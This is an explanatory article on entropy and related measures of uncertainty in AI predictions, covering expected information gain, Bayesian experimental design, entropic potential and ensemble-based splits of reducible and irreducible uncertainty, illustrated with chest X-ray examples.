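# Entropy-based uncertainty measures in AI decision-making

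## What does entropy measure in a prediction?

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. An AI system that outputs probabilities can compute the entropy of each prediction, and engineers use it to gauge how uncertain the prediction is. A program that reads medical scans might report its finding when the entropy is low. When the entropy is high, it might decline to answer, request another test or pass the scan to a radiologist. It can also choose between tests by estimating how far each one would reduce the entropy. Claude Shannon introduced entropy into the theory of communication in 1948, as the limit on how far anyone can compress a message. By the early 1960s, statisticians were using it to decide when an experimenter had collected enough data.

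### Surprise, averaged

A model that reads chest X-rays might assign a probability of 0.9 to a patient's lungs being clear and 0.1 to the patient having pneumonia. These two numbers are the model's *predictive distribution*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes for one input. A model that distinguishes ten diseases assigns ten probabilities, and a language model assigns one to every fragment of text that could come next. The probabilities always add up to one. Researchers often call them the model's beliefs, without implying that the model has a mind.

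The surprise of an outcome is the logarithm of one over its probability. In base 2 the unit is the bit: an outcome with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability one quarter carries 2 bits, and a certain outcome carries none. Logarithms make the surprises of independent events add up, so two tosses of a fair coin carry 2 bits between them. Entropy is the average surprise, where each outcome counts in proportion to its own probability:

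$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

For the X-ray, clear lungs would carry 0.15 bits of surprise and pneumonia 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. If the model had given each outcome a probability of 0.5, the entropy would have been 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. At 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and about four fifths of that comes from the outcome with the 1 percent chance because it would be very surprising.

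Entropy is zero only when one outcome has probability one. With *n* possible outcomes, its maximum is log₂ *n*, reached when all are equally likely. An entropy of 1 bit therefore means complete ignorance on a yes-or-no question, but a good deal of knowledge when there are a thousand possible answers and the maximum is about 10 bits. Papers that use natural logarithms report entropy in nats; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcomes they belong to. A prediction of 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.1 for clear lungs has the same entropy, 0.47 bits, as one with the two probabilities swapped, although the two predictions have different implications for the patient.

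### What an observation changes

If the doctor now orders a blood test that gives the right answer for 90 percent of patients, sick or healthy, the model can revise its probabilities by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for doing so. The rule multiplies the old probability of each outcome by the chance that this outcome would have produced the test result, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. If the test is positive, the products are 0.1 × 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.9 × 0.1 for clear lungs, which are equal, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the test is negative, the products are 0.01 and 0.81, and the probability of pneumonia drops to about 0.012.

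The positive result has raised the entropy, from 0.47 bits to 1. A single observation can do that; on average, observations cannot. By the model's own probabilities a positive result has an 18 percent chance and leaves 1 bit, while a negative result has an 82 percent chance and leaves 0.095 bits. The average is 0.26 bits. This is the *conditional entropy* of the diagnosis *Y* given the test result *X*:

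$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\,H(Y \mid X = x)$$

*Mutual information* is the difference between the original entropy and this average:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The mutual information here is 0.21 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when *X* and *Y* are independent, as they would be if the laboratory chose its results by coin toss. It is also symmetric, so learning the true diagnosis would remove the same 0.21 bits from the uncertainty about the test result. The conditional entropy, which a system can calculate before anyone runs the test, is the entropy it expects to remain afterward.

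Few AI systems follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) lists several other ways to turn data into a predictive distribution, including deep learning, ensembles of models, and in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Entropy can be computed for all of them because it requires only the final probabilities. But observations are guaranteed to reduce entropy on average only if the system follows Bayes' rule exactly and outcomes occur as often as the model's own probabilities imply.

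### The loss a forecaster expects

Average surprise may seem an odd thing to care about when there is a decision to make. Decision theory gives a reason to care. Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, must state a distribution *q*, and then pays a penalty of −log₂ *q*(*y*) when the outcome turns out to be *y*. This penalty is the *log loss*. It is small when the forecaster put a high probability on what happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A forecaster whose real probabilities are *p* expects to pay

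$$-\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 q(y)$$

If the real probability *p* of clear lungs is 0.9, a forecast *q* of 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.47 bits. A forecast of 0.99 raises this to 0.68 bits, because the loss is much larger in the rare cases of pneumonia, and a forecast of 0.5 raises it to a full bit. For two outcomes, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to *q* is proportional to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/*q*, which is zero only when *q* = *p*. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, state that for any finite set of outcomes the expected loss is smallest only when *q* = *p*, and that this minimum is the Shannon entropy of *p*. Entropy is therefore the log loss that forecasters expect from their best possible forecast, judged by their own probabilities.

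Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when no forecaster can lower the expected penalty by stating anything other than their real probabilities. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) summarises this as "honesty is the best policy". Among the many proper rules, log loss is essentially the only one for three or more outcomes whose penalty depends solely on the probability given to what actually happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that minimising log loss over a data set is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the classical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. Most classifiers and language models learn this way, usually under the name of cross-entropy training, so their entropy is in the same units as their training loss.

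### Other losses give other measures

Log loss suits someone whose job is to publish probabilities. Someone who has to act on them usually faces a different loss. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, proposed that the measure of uncertainty should come from the loss at stake, and defined the information in an experiment as the expected drop in that uncertainty. Grünwald and Dawid set out the construction for any decision problem. Write *L*(*y*, *a*) for the loss from taking action *a* when the outcome is *y*. The uncertainty in *p* is then the expected loss of the best action:

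$$H_L(p) = \min_a \sum_y p(y)\,L(y,a)$$

If the actions are probability forecasts and the loss is log loss, the lowest expected loss is the Shannon entropy. Now suppose the outcome is a number *y*, the action is a single guess *a*, and the loss is the squared error (*y* − *a*)². The expected loss equals the variance of *y* plus the squared distance between *a* and the mean of *y*. The best guess is therefore the mean, and the lowest expected loss is the variance.

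Variance and entropy thus follow from the same definition, but they can rank forecasts in opposite orders because entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. A forecast that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 100 has an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 2,500. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over 49, 50 and 51 has a higher entropy, 1.58 bits, but a variance of only two thirds.

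Classification has its own alternatives. A loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one gives, as the measure of uncertainty, one minus the highest probability, which is simply the chance of error by the model's own estimate. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, gives one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For two outcomes the values are:

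| Probability of the likelier outcome | Entropy (log loss), bits | Chance of error (zero-one loss) | Brier uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With two outcomes, entropy and the chance of error always rank predictions in the same order, but with more outcomes the order can differ. A prediction that splits evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit and a 50 percent chance of error. One that puts 0.6 on a single label and 0.1 on each of four others has a higher entropy, 1.77 bits, but a 40 percent chance of error, so it is safer to act on if the aim is to avoid mistakes.

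Even with two outcomes, entropy and expected loss can disagree when one error is worse than the other. Suppose that failing to treat a pneumonia carries a loss of 10 and treating a healthy patient a loss of 1. If the probability of pneumonia is 0.5, the doctor should treat, at an expected loss of 0.5. If it is 0.1, the doctor should still treat, because the expected loss is 0.9 with treatment and 1 without it. As the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the entropy falls by about half while the expected loss nearly doubles. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that two decision-makers with different losses should not necessarily use the same measure of uncertainty. Shannon entropy is therefore a sensible default when nobody has specified the decision, but there is no special reason to prefer it once somebody has.

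Grünwald and Dawid show that these measures are concave for any loss, which means that a blend of two distributions is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. Under Bayesian updating, the current distribution is a blend of the distributions that the possible results would lead to, weighted by the probability of each result. So the expected uncertainty after an observation never exceeds the current uncertainty, whether we use log loss or the doctor's lopsided loss.

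The economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the true state in some decision problem. Entropy is valid because it equals this loss when the problem is to forecast probabilities under log loss. Their definition excludes any loss that would remain even with full knowledge of the state, but no such loss exists for squared error, error counts, or log loss over a finite set of outcomes.

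### Whose uncertainty it is

All of these averages use the model's own probabilities, not the actual frequency of pneumonia among patients with X-rays like this one. Statisticians call the action that minimises expected loss Bayes-optimal, but as Bickford Smith and colleagues stress, the term does not imply that the underlying probabilities match reality.

A forecaster's actual loss, averaged over the true frequencies, is the entropy of the true distribution plus a divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting a different distribution. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sets out this result for proper losses in general. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 0.99 probability of clear lungs, but only 90 percent of them have clear lungs. The entropy of each prediction is 0.08 bits. The average log loss is 0.68 bits, of which 0.47 comes from real variation among the patients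 and 0.21 from the model's overconfidence. That is more than eight times the loss implied by the model's own entropy, and the gap cannot be calculated from the model's probabilities alone.

A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30 percent of the events to which it gives a 30 percent probability occur. A model that is well calibrated at one hospital may be poorly calibrated at another because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it meets in use. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster whose probabilities are mutually consistent and who updates by Bayes' rule, expects to be well calibrated. This is true even of a forecaster with bad starting assumptions, so the expectation is no protection against poor calibration. Low entropy means that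 a model has put nearly all its probability on one answer, but that answer can still be wrong. Measuring how often it is wrong requires comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes.

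## What is expected future entropy, and how is it calculated?

Expected future entropy is the uncertainty a system expects to have left about a particular unknown, such as a diagnosis, after a particular observation it has not yet made, such as a blood test. For a system that follows Bayes' rule, this is the conditional entropy from the X-ray example. To calculate it, the system lists the possible results, updates its probabilities on each one, and takes the entropy of each updated distribution. It then averages these entropies, weighting each by the current probability of its result.

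For the same patient, with a 0.1 probability of pneumonia and a blood test that is right 90 percent of the time, the steps give:

| Test result | Probability of the result | Updated probability of pneumonia | Entropy afterward, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Negative | 0.82 | 0.012 | 0.095 |
| Weighted average | | 0.10 | 0.26 |

*Expected information gain* is present entropy minus expected future entropy, so for the blood test it is 0.47 − 0.26, or 0.21 bits. It is the same quantity as mutual information.

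The system can do the same calculation for any test the hospital could run, so it can compare tests before running them. Suppose test A catches every pneumonia but gives a false alarm for 30 percent of healthy patients, while test B never gives a false alarm but misses 30 percent of pneumonias. For this patient, the expected gain is 0.16 bits from test A and 0.28 bits from test B. If the X-ray had put the probability of pneumonia at 0.9, the two gains would be swapped, so neither test is always more informative. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, calls one experiment at least as informative as another only if it leaves no more expected uncertainty for every starting distribution. By this definition, a test that is right 90 percent of the time is at least as informative as one that is right 80 percent of the time, but tests A and B can't be ranked.

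Running the blood test twice, with independent errors, gives an expected future entropy of 0.14 bits and a total expected gain of 0.33 bits, with 0.21 from the first test and only 0.12 from the second. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) show in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* that if observations are independent once the unknown quantity is fixed, the expected gain from each one is largest when it comes first. This rule holds on average, but not after every result. If the first test is positive, the doctor is at even odds and the second test has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, more than the first one had. If the first test is negative, the second has an expected gain of only 0.03 bits.

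Averaging 0.53 and 0.03, weighted by the probabilities of a positive and a negative result, gives 0.12 again. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the gains from successive steps add up to the gain from the whole experiment, provided the system updates its beliefs about every unknown in the model at each step. Frankel and Kamenica require a similar property of any valid measure of information. The order in which someone reads the news must not, on average, change the total amount of information.

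### Why the average cannot rise

Log loss gives a short proof that exact Bayesian updating never raises entropy on average under the system's own probabilities. One doctor updates on a test result *x* and now has probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*), while another ignores it and keeps the old forecast, *p*(*y*). Under the updated probabilities, the old forecast has an expected log loss of −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log₂ *p*(*y*). This is at least as large as the entropy of the updated distribution, because forecasters minimise their expected log loss by stating their real probabilities.

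Now average both sides over the possible results. The updated probabilities average back to the old ones, as the 0.10 in the last row of the table illustrates, so the average loss from keeping the old forecast is simply the present entropy:

$$H(Y)=\sum_x p(x)\Big[-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log_2 p(y)\Big]\;\ge\;\sum_x p(x)\,H(Y\mid X=x)$$

The two sides are equal only if no possible result would change the probabilities.

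A single result can raise the entropy without contradicting the proof, as a positive blood test does. *Changes in Utility as Information* calls it "common to our experience" that an observation leaves a decision-maker more uncertain. The doctor is still better off after seeing the positive result. The probability of pneumonia is now 0.5, so keeping the old forecast would have an expected log loss of 1.74 bits, and switching to the new one reduces it to 1 bit. The entropy before the test was only 0.47 bits because the doctor thought a positive result unlikely.

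The saving of 0.74 bits is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the updated distribution from the old one. For a negative result, the divergence is 0.10 bits. The information gained from a single result can therefore be measured by either the drop in entropy or the divergence. Unlike the drop in entropy, the divergence is never negative, but it shows only that the probabilities have changed. As Ebrahimi and colleagues point out, it doesn't indicate which distribution is more certain. Averaged over the possible results, both measures equal the expected information gain, here 0.21 bits. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that this equality generally fails for extensions of Shannon entropy, such as the Rényi family of measures.

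### Lindley's measure

Dennis Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) introduced expected information gain as a way to judge experiments. Lindley took the idea from Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal through a noisy channel and a receiver tries to recover it. He replaced the signal with the unknown quantity in an experiment and the channel with the data. Shannon's mutual information then measures how much we can expect to learn from the experiment.

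Lindley meant the measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, in 1972 he included it in a general theory of experimental design, in which the experimenter chooses a utility function and information is one natural choice. Ebrahimi and colleagues recount that in 1979 José Bernardo showed that Lindley's measure is the expected utility of someone who must report a probability distribution and is scored logarithmically. Gaining knowledge is therefore also a decision problem, with log loss as the loss function.

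Rainforth and colleagues describe expected information gain as the most commonly used objective in Bayesian experimental design and typically the best-performing one. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still takes it as the starting point, and machine-learning researchers have adopted it for choosing which data to label.

### When there are too many results to list

The blood test has two possible results, but a language model that asks a user an open question could receive any of billions of replies, too many to list or update on individually. One way to avoid the updating is to calculate how much knowing the disease would reduce uncertainty about the test result. Because mutual information is symmetric, this equals how much the test result would reduce uncertainty about the disease. In the blood test example, the model gives a positive result an 18 percent chance, so the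 test result has an entropy of 0.68 bits. If the model knew whether the patient had pneumonia, the result would still have an entropy of 0.47 bits, because the test is wrong a tenth of the time. The difference is again 0.21 bits, calculated without updating the probability of pneumonia.

For some problems, future entropy has an exact formula. Suppose a doctor's belief about a patient's temperature and the thermometer's errors both follow bell curves with a variance of 1. After a reading, the variance of the belief is one half, whatever the thermometer shows. The entropy of a bell curve is half the base-2 logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so the reading reduces the entropy by exactly half a bit. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives the general result for linear models with Gaussian noise and Gaussian prior beliefs, which is that the observed values move the centre of the updated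 belief but don't affect its spread. The future entropy can therefore be calculated in advance, and no single result can raise the entropy.

The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit raises the entropy of the temperature belief by 0.85 bits, and in large enough units the entropy is negative. Information gain doesn't depend on the units, because changing them adds the same constant to the present and future entropy, and the constant cancels out. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one change of scale.

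Most models have no exact formula, so the system has to simulate. It draws a possible state of the world *y* from its present beliefs, then draws a result *x* that this state could produce. Next it compares how probable *x* is under that state with how probable *x* is on average, across a fresh batch of *M* states drawn from the same beliefs. Repeating this *N* times gives an estimate of the expected information gain:

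$$\text{gain}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p(x_n\mid y_n)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(x_n\mid y'_m)}$$

This is called nested Monte Carlo, because each of the *N* outer draws needs its own inner average. Rainforth and colleagues describe two drawbacks. First, the estimate is biased for any finite *M*. The logarithm of a noisy average tends to be too low, and because the average is in the denominator, the estimated gain tends to be too high. Second, the method is slow. Halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation. Newer schemes combine inner averages of different sizes and can remove the bias entirely. When there are few possible results, as with a classifier that chooses among ten labels, the system can list them instead, without nesting.

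### What the information is about

The expected gain from an observation depends on the prediction target. Every figure so far has been about the diagnosis. If the hospital instead wants to predict the result of a second blood test, the first test has an expected gain of only 0.09 bits, compared with 0.21 for the disease.

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that this ordering holds when the observations are independent once the unknown quantity is fixed. The first blood test carries information about the second only because both depend on the disease, and the second test's own errors remove some of that information. In the classical statistical models they studied, the gain about a future outcome is a small fraction of the gain about the underlying quantity, and the gap grows quickly with sample size. The ordering can fail when observations influence each other directly, as successive readings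 in a time series often do. Today's reading may then help predict tomorrow's even if it reveals little about the long-run average.

In machine learning, the usual targets are a model's parameters, its prediction for one input, and its predictions for future inputs. The parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a Bayesian model has a probability distribution over them. Information gain about the parameters is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). For future predictions, researchers use *expected predictive information gain*, which treats a future input and its label together as the unknown.

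Many different parameter settings can lead to the same predictions, so Bickford Smith and colleagues caution that uncertainty about parameters need not track uncertainty about predictions, even though every prediction depends on the parameters. For example, a model of chest X-rays might have one parameter for the typical brightness of a scanner that the hospital has retired. An old image from that scanner could greatly reduce uncertainty about this parameter without improving predictions for any future patient.

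The choice matters less in simpler models. In the models Ebrahimi and colleagues examined, an experiment designed to learn the parameters loses some information about future outcomes, but one designed for prediction loses far more information about the parameters. An experimenter unsure of the purpose would therefore do better to target the parameters. That advice doesn't obviously carry over to neural networks, which can have billions of parameters that nobody wants to know for their own sake.

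Almost anything can be a target, as long as the system can simulate the target and the observation together. Rainforth and colleagues' examples include the highest point of an unknown function and the output of an algorithm.

### The general definition

Bickford Smith and colleagues offer a definition that depends on neither Bayes' rule nor log loss and covers any system that turns data into predictions. It has five ingredients:

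- a target *z*, the quantity that the system needs to know
- a loss, which fixes how to measure uncertainty about the target
- a horizon *m*, the number of new observations
- a policy *π*, the rule for gathering those observations
- an updating method, which turns the enlarged data set into new probabilities

Write *pₙ* for the system's distribution over the target after *n* observations. With *H_L*, as before, for the uncertainty under a loss *L*, the *expected uncertainty reduction* is

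$$\text{EUR}(\pi,m)=H_L(p_n)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{world},\,\pi}\big[H_L(p_{n+m})\big]$$

where the average runs over the data that the world would actually produce under the policy.

Changing the loss can change which observation looks best. For the patient with a 0.1 probability of pneumonia, test B, which has no false alarms, had the larger information gain. But under the doctor's loss of 10 for an untreated pneumonia and 1 for treating a healthy patient, the expected loss without a test is 0.9. Test A, which catches every pneumonia, would reduce it to 0.27 and test B to 0.30, so test A is slightly better.

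The horizon can be one label or a whole new data set, and it need not be fixed in advance. DeGroot also considered experimenters who continue until their uncertainty falls to a set level and try to reach it in as few experiments as possible. The policy matters because a model would learn different things from a thousand X-rays of random patients than from a thousand that doctors found hard to read. The definition uses the system's actual update procedure. If engineers will retrain a neural network from scratch, *pₙ₊ₘ* is the retrained network's prediction, including any variation from the random numbers used in training.

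Nobody can calculate this quantity directly, since it depends on data that don't exist yet from a process that nobody fully knows. In practice, the model simulates the future data itself. Retraining a large network on every simulated data set would take too much computation, so engineers usually assume that the network will update by Bayes' rule, even when it won't. With log loss, these substitutions turn the expected uncertainty reduction into Lindley's expected information gain.

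The estimated change in entropy can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that half of the patients with such X-rays have pneumonia, while the model's estimate is a tenth. Half of the blood tests will then be positive. Each positive result leaves the model with 1 bit of entropy and each negative one with 0.095 bits, so the average afterward is 0.55 bits, up from 0.47. The model predicted that entropy would fall by 0.21 bits on average, but it actually rises by 0.08. The test still makes the model's forecasts much better. Their average log loss falls from 1.74 bits to 0.83, because the model was far too confident that these patients were healthy and the positive results partly correct this. A system that judged the test by whether entropy fell would wrongly rate it as unhelpful.

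Bickford Smith and colleagues expect both substitutions to become less accurate as the horizon grows, because errors in the simulated data and the simulated updating accumulate. If the horizon is infinite, the expected reduction is the reducible part of the present uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible. Because no real system has infinite data, they suggest giving this split less weight in practice and estimating how much a realistic amount of data would reduce uncertainty. Even that estimate can be badly wrong when a model has seen few examples, as their experiments on simple models illustrate. Rainforth and colleagues accept that reasoning about data not yet gathered always depends partly on the model, but they advise that a rule of thumb can work better than information gain when nobody can build an accurate model.

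### Entropic potential

A more recent proposal scores events by their effect on future entropy. An event, for Zilberman (2025), in *Extending the Entropic Potential of Events for Uncertainty Quantification and Decision-Making*, can be an observation, an action or a change to a model's parameters. The *entropic potential* of an event *A* compares the expected entropy of a system's state *X* at a later time *T* if the event happens with the expected entropy if it doesn't, or if something else happens instead:

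$$Z(T,A)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(X_T\mid A)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[H(X_T\mid \neg A)\big]$$

Zilberman calls events with a negative potential beneficial and events with a positive one harmful.

For a test that leaves the patient's condition unchanged, this is mostly the same as information gain, apart from the sign. If the event is running the blood test and the alternative is running no test, the potential is 0.26 − 0.47 = −0.21 bits, the negative of the expected information gain. If the alternative is test B, which would leave 0.19 bits, the potential of the same blood test is +0.07 bits and the test counts as harmful. The formula doesn't specify which alternative to use, so the number means little until someone chooses one. The definition from Bickford Smith and colleagues makes the same comparison by calculating the expected reduction in entropy for each test and subtracting one from the other.

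The labels work even less well for single results. If the event is a positive blood test and the alternative is a negative one, the potential is about +0.90 bits. A positive test would then count as a harmful event, even though it may get the patient treated.

The idea comes from physics. Zilberman's earlier paper, *The Entropic Potential of Events in Deterministic and Indeterministic Systems*, describes a device that drops an ice cube into water if a random number generator gives a particular number. If the ice drops with probability *p* and melting would raise the entropy by Δ*S*, the entropic potential is (1 − *p*)Δ*S* when the ice drops and −*p*Δ*S* when it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two values cancel out, because learning what the generator did has no effect on the average entropy of the water. The same calculation for the blood test gives +0.53 bits for a positive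 result and −0.37 for a negative one. Their weighted average is −0.21, because the formula now measures the entropy of a belief instead of physical entropy, and evidence is expected to make beliefs more certain.

Entropic potential goes beyond Lindley's measure for actions that change the system. A blood test doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia, but a robot's move changes the location it is uncertain about. The expected entropy can then rise even if the robot's beliefs are perfectly Bayesian, because the proof above applies only when the unknown quantity stays fixed. Zilberman gives the example of an agent on a grid whose moves sometimes don't go as intended, and associates moves that reduce the entropy of its future location with progress toward the goal. But an agent that keeps pushing into a corner also has a very predictable location, and it may never reach the goal.

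The paper's three conceptual examples are the agent on the grid, a Bayesian update and a network of sensors with occasional faults. None includes a numerical result. Zilberman reports no experiment or simulation, leaves empirical testing to future work, and notes that the preprint has had no formal peer review. He suggests that entropic potential could serve as a reward for learning agents, help explain a model's decisions and reduce false alarms in anomaly detection. Engineers could test the claim about false alarms by comparing a detector based on entropic potential with an ordinary threshold detector on recorded sensor data.

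## Can a model tell which of its uncertainty more data would remove?

A chest X-ray model may give pneumonia a probability of 0.5 because the image is blurred, or because its training data included few similar patients. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. More training data might reduce the uncertainty in the second case but not in the first, so engineers want to know how much of the entropy it could remove. They usually estimate this by training an *ensemble*, which is several models for the same task, and comparing their predictions.

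### Splitting the entropy

Suppose ten networks examine two X-rays. For X-ray A, every network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.5. For X-ray B, five networks give 0.9 and five give 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both images, but the individual predictions have different entropies:

| | Probabilities of pneumonia | Entropy of the average, bits | Average entropy of the members, bits | Disagreement, bits |
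|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A | all 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| X-ray B | half 0.9, half 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

*Ensemble disagreement* is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If *pₘ* is the prediction of member *m* and *p̄* is the average over all *M* members, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+\text{disagreement}$$

Because entropy is concave, disagreement is never negative. It is zero only when all the members give the same probabilities.

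Disagreement is also the expected information gain from learning which network is right. Suppose that one of the ten networks is right and that each is equally likely to be. For X-ray B, learning the diagnosis would reduce the uncertainty about which group of five contains the right network from 1 bit to 0.47, a drop of 0.53 bits. By symmetry, learning which network is right would reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis by the same amount. For X-ray A, learning either one would reveal nothing about the other.

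In a Bayesian model, the ensemble members are possible settings of the parameters, weighted by their probabilities, and disagreement is the expected information gain about the parameters. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) named this the BALD score and used it to choose training data. Calculating the gain directly for 10,000 unlabelled X-rays with two possible labels each would require 20,000 updates to the parameter probabilities. The ensemble formula avoids these updates by using the same symmetry as in the blood test example, and it works even for models with infinitely many parameters.

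The two X-rays would rank equally on total entropy alone. Houlsby and colleagues point to earlier demonstrations in which selecting by total entropy repeatedly picked inputs near the boundary between two classes or in regions with noisy labels. BALD avoids this by subtracting the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, which estimates the label noise.

Most researchers treat the average entropy of the members as the irreducible (aleatoric) part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement between them as the reducible (epistemic) part. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes this split as standard.

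### Sampling the members

The exact calculation averages over every possible setting of the parameters, but a large network has far too many, so engineers use a sample. In a *deep ensemble*, they train the same network several times on the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the members differ only through randomness in training, such as their initial weights and the order of the data. A bootstrap ensemble also gives each member a different random resample of the data, so it captures some of the variation due to which patients happened to be in the training data.

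Training ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one, and dropout sampling takes less. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step, and engineers can leave it on when the network makes predictions. In *How useful is Active Learning for Image-based Plant Phenotyping?* (2020), for example, the network processes each image several times with a different random part switched off, and the outputs serve as the ensemble members' predictions. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) used an approximation of this kind to calculate BALD for image classifiers. However, dropout samples may all represent much the same solution, a problem called mode collapse. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) proposed ensembles as a remedy.

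Smaller models allow a closer approximation. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a system that learns a person's preferences by asking them to compare two options at a time. It scores each possible question using 50 settings sampled from its beliefs about the person. The score is high when the settings predict different answers, and low when they all predict that the person will answer inconsistently.

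### The case for the split

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction with a coin and a Swahili word. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but no amount of study would settle the coin flip. They accept that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to answer immediately, but it matters when the person can decline, wait or look for more information.

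If the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is right, labelling more images like X-ray B should improve the model, while a doctor with X-ray A needs a sharper image or a different test. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) says more generally that more data won't help when the uncertainty is mainly irreducible, but better data or models could help when it is mainly reducible. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) lists choosing training data, declining to answer and detecting unfamiliar inputs among the uses of the split.

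*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that, under two conditions, disagreement is the model's best estimate of how far its predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. The conditions are that the model updates by Bayes' rule and that the data eventually single out one setting of the parameters. Only the entropy of that setting's prediction would then remain. Because the setting isn't known in advance, the remaining entropy is estimated by averaging over all the settings, which gives the average member entropy. Both estimates depend on the probabilities the model currently assigns to the settings, so they can be inaccurate if those probabilities are.

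### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that mutual information, the disagreement that the formula counts as reducible uncertainty, measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Suppose a model knows nothing about a group of patients and treats every probability of pneumonia from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its total entropy is 1 bit, of which the formula counts 0.72 bits as irreducible and 0.28 as reducible. A second model knows that either all of these patients have pneumonia or none do, and considers the two equally likely. It knows more than the first model, yet its disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum.

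Wimmer and colleagues also want the measure to depend only on how spread out the beliefs are, not on where they are centred. Disagreement fails this requirement too. It is 0.039 bits when the model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.068 bits when they are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. The effect can be smaller than they suggest. For beliefs spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, they report 0.08 bits, but exact integration gives 0.043.

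They also wrongly claim that disagreement can fail to rise when beliefs spread out around the same mean, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats this. Since entropy is concave, spreading the members' probabilities around a fixed mean can only lower their average entropy or leave it unchanged, so disagreement can't fall. The example in the paper changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the claim.

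This also weakens the objection about the model that knows nothing. If we move half the probability in its evenly spread beliefs to 0 and half to 1, the spread increases but the mean stays the same. Any measure that always rises with spread must then be higher for the all-or-nothing beliefs. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* recommends the variance of the members' probabilities instead of disagreement. Variance doesn't depend on the location of the beliefs, but it is also higher for the all-or-nothing beliefs, at 0.25 compared with 0.083 for the evenly spread ones.

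The objection to the irreducible uncertainty estimate is harder to answer. With no data, the model's estimate is 0.72 bits, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues note that the average member entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real noise, because it depends on beliefs that are still wrong.

They doubt that reducible and irreducible uncertainty should add up to the total. They argue that total and reducible uncertainty should both be at their maximum before training. If both maximums are 1 bit, subtraction leaves no irreducible uncertainty, even when the labels are coin flips. This is a good argument against using any such split to measure ignorance. It is weaker if disagreement is used only to forecast how far entropy will fall. Before training, that forecast can reasonably include some remaining noise, and 0.72 bits is the correct average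 under the model's prior.

### Testing the forecast

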